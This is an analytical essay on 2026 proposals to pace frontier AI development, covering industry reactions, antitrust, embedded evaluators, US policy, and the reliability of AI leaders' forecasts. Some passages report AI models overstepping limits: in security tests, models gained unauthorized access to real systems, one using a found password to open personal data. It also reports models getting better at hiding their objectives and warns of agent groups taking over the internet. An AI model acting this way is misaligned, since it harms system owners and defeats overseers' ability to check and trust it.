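On July 28, employees of the leading labs published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). By August 2, 1,324 people had signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever (Willison, 2026). According to the Institute for Progress, a think tank, the petition makes three claims: AI companies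 are close to fully automating their research, this would be dangerous, and having the option to slow down is a good response. Someone could accept all three claims and still oppose a slowdown today.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the obstacle to a slowdown. Every lab might prefer that they all slow down rather than all race, but each does better by racing no matter what the others do. The problem would be easier if a lab's leaders believed that racing might kill them too, because they would then gain nothing from racing once the others had stopped. They would only need to know that the others had stopped. The difficulty of the problem therefore depends partly on how seriously the leaders take their own warnings.

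The lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws didn't want to wait for the federal government. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they asked the labs to agree among themselves immediately on a framework for pacing AI development.

Amodei published his own plan about a week later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a badly aligned group of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His plan has three steps:

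1. Each lab gives outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the kind of access that employees have. They check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments and how it trains its models.
2. Labs in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

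Anthropic committed to the first step at once, and OpenAI did too. Amodei doesn't want to halt training, and he thinks progress would still seem fast. He says a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In June he had warned policymakers against adopting measures tougher than testing before the dangers justified them. He changed his mind within three months, which somewhat supports Transformer's criticism that his step-by-step approach was too slow.

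### Who agreed and who objected

Altman supported the idea. He wrote on X that progress should be "slower than it otherwise could be" because safety work has real costs (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). On September 23 he told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable and called for global standards (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). He ruled out even a 0.1% risk, according to a Chinese account of the speech (IT之家, 2026, *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼联合国演讲*). He also said that OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again.

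No developer could follow the 0.1% rule literally, because none can show that a frontier model poses no risk. Altman's more practical test, from the same speech, is that a company shouldn't train a model unless it can make an extremely strong case that people will be able to control it. The hard part is deciding who judges that case. If OpenAI judges its own case, the test adds little to what the company already promises.

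Musk reposted Amodei's essay with the comment "Dario is right", and Hassabis thought the direction was correct but the details needed work. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed slower, deliberate development but said that a handful of companies shouldn't control it. His colleague Suleyman shared the goal of safety but worried that Anthropic makes the risks worse by treating Claude too much like a person.

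Zuckerberg and Huang opposed a coordinated slowdown. Zuckerberg argued that every lab already has the incentive to train its models safely, because it would face "significant liability" if they did harm. This argument works for damage that a company can pay for. If a startup worth $50 billion caused $300 billion of damage, it could pay for only a sixth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit would not make it careful enough. A company as large as Meta might survive such a bill, so his argument is stronger for Meta than for most of its competitors.

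Huang says market forces are enough and no new laws are necessary. Customers do punish companies that sell unreliable products, but the victims of a rogue model may not be customers of the company that made it.

The objectors could also fairly complain that nobody has explained what pacing means. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, supports working out the details but admits that they don't exist yet, so each side can attack or praise a version it has imagined. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing by when developers reach a given level of capability. Capability is closer to what worries people than computing power is, but it is harder to measure. A limit on computing power also might not slow progress much. If labs tripled what they got from the same chips every year, they would get nine times as much after two years, even under a complete freeze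 on computing power.

The most common objection in Washington to slowing American AI labs is competition from China. The AI Futures Project replies that slowing American labs would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have less capable American models to draw on. This is plausible where Chinese developers copy American models, for example by distillation. The effect matters less the closer they get to the frontier on their own.

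### Would the labs be breaking the law?

Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they offer. For example, two bakeries can't agree to bake less bread, even if they say people eat too much of it. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the law might also prevent labs from agreeing to a pause. Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination would need government support.

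*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the labs' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The suspicion is reasonable, because companies that may legally discuss how fast to improve their products could easily end up discussing customers and prices. A government could avoid most of the problem by setting the limits itself, since the companies then wouldn't need to agree on them with each other. It could also let them share safety findings without letting them agree on release dates.

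### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish banks, while METR can't punish anyone. He also points out that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Amodei wants governments to make other labs accept evaluators, but evaluators who can't impose penalties would still depend on publicity.

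The framework that Anthropic published in June would at least protect evaluators' freedom to publish their concerns, including any about how the company behaved during the review, as long as they kept confidential information secret. If an agency could also act on their findings, companies would face some of the pressure that Karpf finds missing. Until a government adopts something like this framework, a company that ignores its evaluators risks little more than bad press.

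### What Washington has done

On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs agencies to set up a framework for releasing frontier models securely (Mintz's *AI Washington Report July 2026 Edition* (2026)). Agencies were to develop a classified process for assessing those models and a clearinghouse for cybersecurity information. The order is voluntary for companies, but Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) says it still went further than any earlier federal intervention in the AI industry.

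The government soon required Anthropic to get approval before any foreign national could use two of its new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a way to get around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said that to comply, it had to switch off both models for everyone. It disputed how serious the flaw was and argued that the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026). The government later also intervened over OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

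Anthropic had just asked for a government power to block dangerous models, but its proposed framework would tie that power to published evaluations, consistent standards and a chance to appeal, so its objection is not necessarily inconsistent. The episode is a good argument for writing such limits into law, because a sufficiently worried government will act without them.

In September the White House still opposed a slowdown. Trump said the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI (ABC News' *Top AI leaders to meet with Trump at White House* (2026)). Altman's forum and Amodei's third step both need the US government to take part, so neither can make much progress while the White House holds this position. House Speaker Mike Johnson also opposed a pause because of competition with China, but accepted a need for transparency and oversight, according to the Korean news site inews24.

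On September 29, Trump had lunch at the White House with Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang, Nadella, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and others. He promised never to "stifle" AI, and announced that he and the company leaders had signed a voluntary accord on internal and external reviews of the technology. He also praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). The accord gave Amodei and Altman some of the outside review they wanted, while Zuckerberg and Huang got Trump's commitment not to limit AI's growth.

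Congress had begun work on a law in June, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. FGS Global calls it the most significant bipartisan attempt up to then at a federal framework for AI. Lawmakers circulate a discussion draft for comment before they introduce a bill, so the act would have to become law unusually quickly to take effect within the 6 to 12 months in which Amodei feared a catastrophic botnet. The states have moved faster, and Illinois passed the first law requiring annual independent audits of frontier models.

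### Safety rules leave out jobs

A model that could replace every paralegal in the country would pass the tests in all three leaders' plans, as long as it was useless for making weapons and never disobeyed anyone. Anthropic's four categories of danger don't include unemployment. The company put its ideas about displaced workers in a second document, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Hassabis asks what economic models a world without scarcity will need, but gives his standards body no role in answering that question. Altman's forum would share access to AI between countries, which might help their economies but wouldn't guarantee anyone an income.

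The government's measures have the same gap. The June order is about innovation and security, and the September accord is about reviewing the technology.

It makes sense to handle AI safety and economic policy separately, because experts in bioweapons aren't experts in unemployment insurance and a bill that covered both would draw more opposition. But the separation also makes it easy for Congress to pass a safety law and leave the taxes and payments for later. Amodei argues for both testing models and slowing job losses, and he could then get everything he wants on testing but no law on job losses.

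### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when firms shape the rules that govern them to protect themselves. In AI, critics worry that such rules would hurt small companies and open-source developers. Suppose complying with a testing regime costs $20 million a year. That would be 0.1% of revenue for a lab that takes in $20 billion a year, but 20% for a startup that takes in $100 million. The large lab might be happy to pay if the rule kept the startup out of the market.

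Amodei and Hassabis both answer this. The startup in the example falls below Anthropic's financial thresholds unless it spends over $1 billion on research. Hassabis exempts every model below the frontier and would put open-source representatives on the board. His exemption gives less protection to a startup that is catching up, because the startup would face the full cost of testing just as it began to compete with the large labs.

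A second kind of capture could happen inside the regulator. Hassabis expects the industry to provide most of the standards body's money, and the labs would help design its first tests. He says it should later write its own secret tests, so that labs can't train their models to pass. Government agencies can be captured too. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, which later crashed twice, killing 346 people. Anthropic recognizes that labs might look for the most lenient evaluator, and suggests having the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to labs at random.

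Amodei mentions the charge of regulatory capture in his September essay but doesn't answer it in detail. He also writes that a coordinated slowdown would give the labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This will encourage his critics, because a slowdown on those terms would also keep the leading companies ahead.

The best evidence that Anthropic isn't only protecting itself is that its proposal leaves out two requests a purely self-interested company would probably have made. Companies that want favorable regulation often ask for a weak federal law that overrides stricter state ones, and for protection from lawsuits once they comply. Anthropic opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes something at least as strict as its own proposal, and says that compliance shouldn't protect a company from liability under state law.

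Musk doubts that government officials understand frontier models well enough to judge them, and has instead suggested giving competitors a week or two to examine each new one. Competitors have the skill to find faults and a strong incentive to report them. They also have an incentive to exaggerate, since they would profit from each week of delay. The examination would also teach them a lot about a rival product. A regulator could still use their reports if it checked the claims itself, but it would need expertise that Musk doubts governments have.

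## How far the leaders' statements can be trusted

The leaders know things about their models that outsiders don't, but most of them also own shares whose price depends on what people believe AI will do. Anyone who uses their statements has to allow for what they stand to gain.

### Why promises and warnings can both pay

Promises about AGI help companies raise money. Morris (2024) pointed out in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* that Musk was seeking billions from investors for xAI when he predicted in April 2024 that AI would soon be smarter than any person. Electrek (2026) contrasts his talk of AGI with deliveries at his car company, Tesla, which fell 9% from 2024 to 2025. Promises also help with hiring, since a talented researcher may prefer the lab whose leader says it is about to build the most important technology in history.

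Critics suspect that warnings benefit the companies too, because they advertise AI's power. The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He’s Building a God* noted in June 2026 that Amodei was warning of catastrophe just as his company neared a valuation of $1 trillion. It argued that he wants to write his own rules, as every chief executive does. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, writes that the combination of AI's enormous risk and enormous potential is in some ways the company's main selling point.

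Together, these arguments are too broad. If optimism and alarm are both sales pitches, nothing a leader could say would count as honest. A leader's motive for making a claim is a good reason to check it, but it doesn't make the claim false. Drug companies profit from saying that their drugs work, and many of the drugs do work.

### Statements that cost something

One reply is that people should give more weight to statements that hurt the speaker. Suppose you think a leader is as likely to believe his warnings as to merely find them useful. If 90% of sincere leaders and 70% of insincere ones would publish an alarming essay, reading one should raise your confidence that he is sincere only from 50% to 56%. If 60% of sincere leaders and 10% of insincere ones would give up a big customer over the same concern, seeing him do that should raise it from 50% to 86%.

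Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon is the best real example. After the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, President Trump said in February 2026 that he had told all federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with the company in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September.

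The Pentagon contract was worth $200 million, about 1% of the $16.8 billion that Anthropic took in during the third quarter of 2026. The label could cost the company far more if it scares off other customers, but Anthropic may not have expected the government to go that far. The refusal is strong evidence that Anthropic meant what it said about surveillance and weapons. It is hardly any evidence about when powerful AI will arrive or how many jobs it will take, because the company could sincerely believe its forecasts and still be wrong.

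Amodei gave an older example in March 2025, when an interviewer asked how he would answer a cynic who called Anthropic's mission marketing. He said that shortly before ChatGPT came out, the company held back its first version of Claude for about six months because it wasn't sure the model was safe and didn't want to start a race (Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025)). He also mentioned years of research into how models work internally, which had no commercial value at the time. The delay may well have cost Anthropic a lot of money. But this is Amodei's own account, and a company might also have waited because it doubted its product was good enough.

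Employees who resign over the dangers of AI give up a salary and sometimes shares, so their concerns are worth taking seriously. In its column *Behind the Curtain: What if they're right?*, Axios counted at least ten people who had quit the biggest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology. Ten is a small number, though, and people who see no danger have no reason to resign and say so. Leaving can also turn out to be very profitable. Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI partly because they thought its leaders weren't taking the dangers seriously, and they are now billionaires. To judge their sincerity, one would have to know what they expected when they left.

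### What Anthropic told investors

The prospectus that Anthropic published on October 26, 2026, before selling shares to the public, looks like the most self-damaging statement of all. In it, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the section on risks fills 93 of the 335 pages and has about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's.

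The length of the list is weak evidence of how dangerous Claude is. The law requires companies to disclose risks to investors, who can sue if a company leaves out something important, so lawyers have a strong reason to include too much. Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, had the second-longest list in the same comparison, at 50,400 words, but that doesn't mean quantum computers are almost as dangerous as Claude.

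The specific admissions are more informative. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during security tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then opened someone's personal information. The company also said it may become less able to measure whether its models are well behaved, because they are getting better at hiding their objectives. Competitors and regulators can use such facts against Anthropic, and it could face lawsuits if it misstated them.

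Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the prospectus plays down the danger. He says it mentions existential risk only briefly, treats misbehaving models as a fairly ordinary problem, and understates how much the company would sacrifice for safety. If he is right, this counts against the simplest version of the marketing theory, because a company that used warnings of doom mainly to impress investors would have emphasized them in the document written for investors. But it also raises the worry that Anthropic describes the same danger more forcefully to the public than to the people buying its shares.

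### Four dated forecasts

A track record is a better guide than motives. The table has one forecast from each of four leaders.

| | What he said | Deadline | Outcome | Precise enough to score? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei, March 2025 | "I think we'll be there in three to six months", meaning a world where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | Missed. Anthropic reported over 90% of its own code a year later | Mostly, but he didn't say whose code |
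| Musk, April 2024 | He guessed there would be AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" | End of 2025 | Missed | The date is clear, but there is no test |
| Altman, October 2025 | It is "plausible" that OpenAI will have "an intern-level AI research assistant" | September 2026 | OpenAI says it succeeded | Barely |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | AGI is five to ten years away | 2031 to 2036 | Not yet due | He defines AGI in detail, but judges could still disagree |

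Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code is the most useful because it contains a number. In the fall of 2025 he told Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was true of many teams but "not uniformly". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which draws partly on private conversations with employees, put the figure at around 50% of merged code, the code that engineers add to the company's shared codebase.

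Both figures could be accurate for the same week. Suppose engineers merged 10,000 lines of code and AI wrote half of them. If AI also wrote 40,000 lines of small scripts that people ran once and threw away, it wrote 50% of the merged code and 90% of all the code. Most people who heard the forecast probably weren't thinking of throwaway scripts.

Casual claims continued to exceed official ones. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted an Anthropic engineer, Boris Cherny, as saying that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Five months later, Anthropic's own figure was more than 80% of merged code (Ghosh, 2026). The company passed 90% by September, according to its prospectus.

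Amodei's prediction came true at his own company after about 18 months, rather than the three to six he had forecast. If he meant all software, he was further off, since most other businesses were still far below 90% in early 2026. But dismissing the forecast as hype would have been a bigger mistake than his. Even Redwood's skeptical post expected Anthropic to reach 90% by about June 2026, which was probably a little too early.

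The share of code written by AI is also a weaker measure of automation than it seems. In the month when Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code, it led only 26% of the company's AI research and development, by Anthropic's own measure (Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026)). Redwood guessed that engineers whose AI writes 90% of their code are less than twice as productive, partly because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value.

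Amodei made a better forecast in the same March 2025 interview. He said he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that within two to four years models would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and do anything a remote worker can do. The forecast gives a probability, a range of dates and a fairly clear description, so people can check in March 2029 whether it came true.

### Musk's moving deadline

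Musk has repeatedly postponed his predicted date for AGI. In May 2024, asked on X how long it would be until AGI, he answered "Next year", according to Gizmodo (2025). At Davos in January 2026, he said AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and "no later than next year" (transcript from the World Economic Forum). By giving a later date, he implicitly conceded that AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025.

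On August 31, 2026, Elon Musk wrote that AI would do anything digital "at a superhuman level by the end of next year". Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, compares this with Musk's April 2024 forecast. The forecast date was about 20 months away then and 16 months away in August 2026, so it had moved only four months closer in more than two years. Jin (2026), in the Russian news report *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года*, writes that by late September Musk was allowing for 2028.

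Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI, thinks Musk's errors serve to drive up his companies' share prices. Musk may also just be an optimist. He has missed deadlines for landing on Mars and for delivering Tesla's Cybertruck, where being late was embarrassing, and he ended his Davos interview by saying it is better to be "an optimist and wrong rather than a pessimist and right". Either way, his predicted dates have tended to be too early, so it makes sense to add time to them. His misses don't mean that AI is progressing slowly, because predictions can be too early even when progress is fast.

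Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists 44 failed forecasts by 30 people, including six by Musk. It can't show who is the worst forecaster, because it leaves out predictions that came true and people who never give dates.

### A success that OpenAI judged for itself

Altman's forecast seems to have been the most accurate. OpenAI announced in early September 2026 that it had created its automated research intern, and Altman repeated the claim on stage that month, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We now have an AI research intern’*. Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) quotes the company's definition of the intern as a system that carries out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

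The definition is reasonable, and today's models plausibly meet it. But success would have seemed plausible even if OpenAI had failed, "intern-level" sets no clear standard, and OpenAI judged its own success. The company's next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, will be a much better test if OpenAI publishes the tasks in advance and lets outsiders grade the results.

Altman's recollections of his own views are also worth checking against what he wrote at the time. In an interview published around the start of September 2026, he said a year earlier he hadn't thought the world would be on a short path to superintelligence. But in June 2025 he opened an essay by saying the takeoff had started.

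None of the dates Hassabis has given for AGI has arrived, so nobody can check his forecasts yet. He has at least changed his date openly and in the direction that recent progress suggests.

### How the message changed in 2026

In October, most American adults polled by AP-NORC said AI was developing too fast. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data. Neither result shows by itself that opinion worsened during the year, but protests became more common in Washington, in San Francisco and near planned data centers.

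Some of the hostility was violent. Prosecutors charged a man with attempted murder for allegedly throwing a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home, and according to court documents, he planned to harm other AI executives too. Altman wrote afterwards that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives". Axios' *AI backlash grows as industry splits on how to tell its story* describes three ways AI leaders were then talking about the technology. Altman compared AI to electricity or the internet, Amodei stressed the dangers, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented it as a gradual improvement to products people already use.

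Altman's tone then became more reassuring about jobs, and by November he was criticizing the idea of giving up control in exchange for cures as a bad "sales pitch". VandeHei, summarizing Kevin Roose's book, says many former colleagues complain that Altman tells different people different things. Some of them are now his rivals, but their complaint is still a good reason to compare what he tells investors, lawmakers and the public within the same few weeks.

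Anthropic was preparing to sell shares for much of this time. It filed a confidential draft of its prospectus on June 1, and its shares began trading in November. The planned sale did not stop Amodei from warning in September that AI agents might take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. That same month, Evan Hubinger, who leads safety work at Anthropic, wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" (The Straits Times). The October prospectus was much calmer, but securities lawyers usually write in restrained language.

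A softer tone is therefore weak evidence of what a leader believes. Altman may have changed his mind about jobs because of the evidence, because frightening people had become dangerous, or because OpenAI was preparing its own sale of shares, and his speech would have been much the same in each case. Altman and Amodei's call for slower progress in September also matched what most of the public wanted, though the Hugging Face break-in had given them a new reason to make it.

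A leader's statement is easier to trust when he gives a reason that others can check. If he says that unemployment has stayed lower than he expected, others can check the unemployment figures, whatever his motives. A change in what the company does, such as delaying a model, is even more informative. A company that replaces "apocalypse" with "transition" in its speeches may have changed only its wording.

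### Four questions to ask about a claim

Readers and officials can learn a good deal from four questions. The table applies them to three claims whose deadlines are still ahead.

| | Agents could take over the internet (Amodei) | AI will do anything digital better than people (Musk) | An automated AI researcher (OpenAI) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is it dated? | March to September 2027 | End of 2027 | March 2028 |
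| Does it name something measurable? | Hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but only as something that could happen | No | Not yet |
| Has the company acted on it? | Partly | He plans solar-powered AI satellites | Yes, it is central to the company's research |
| Do its researchers agree? | Some say so publicly | Unclear | Its chief scientist signed a petition saying that labs are close |

Warnings are harder to check than promises, even when they give a date, because people may act to prevent the harm. If no agents take over the internet by September 2027, Amodei may have been wrong, or the precautions he asked for may have worked. Officials could ask him to name a sign that should appear even if the precautions succeed, such as a model that can take over a large simulated network in a test. His estimate of a 10–25% chance that AI destroys humanity has no date, so nothing in the next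 few years could show it was too high.

A measurable quantity is most useful when a company defines it in advance and reports it regularly. Anthropic has promised to do this for the share of research that Claude leads. How far a statement can be trusted also depends on where it appears. Redwood trusts precise statements in Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports that come with new models, far more than Amodei's offhand remarks, because more people check the system cards for mistakes.

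Companies' actions often only partly match their claims. Anthropic agreed to let outside evaluators in, which fits Amodei's warning. But as Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, the company won't slow down unless the whole industry does, and it says it will lose to its rivals if it can't use AI to speed up its AI development. A company that fears a race could behave this way and still be sincere, but an official should plan for it to keep going.

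Researchers' agreement with their company's leaders is weak evidence, much weaker than disagreement, since they own shares and many joined because they already shared the company's outlook. An Anthropic employee told a conference in 2025 that AI was writing 90% of the company's code, but Redwood asked other employees and found that this was wrong. Asking people at competing labs also helps, because they have less reason to protect each other's claims.
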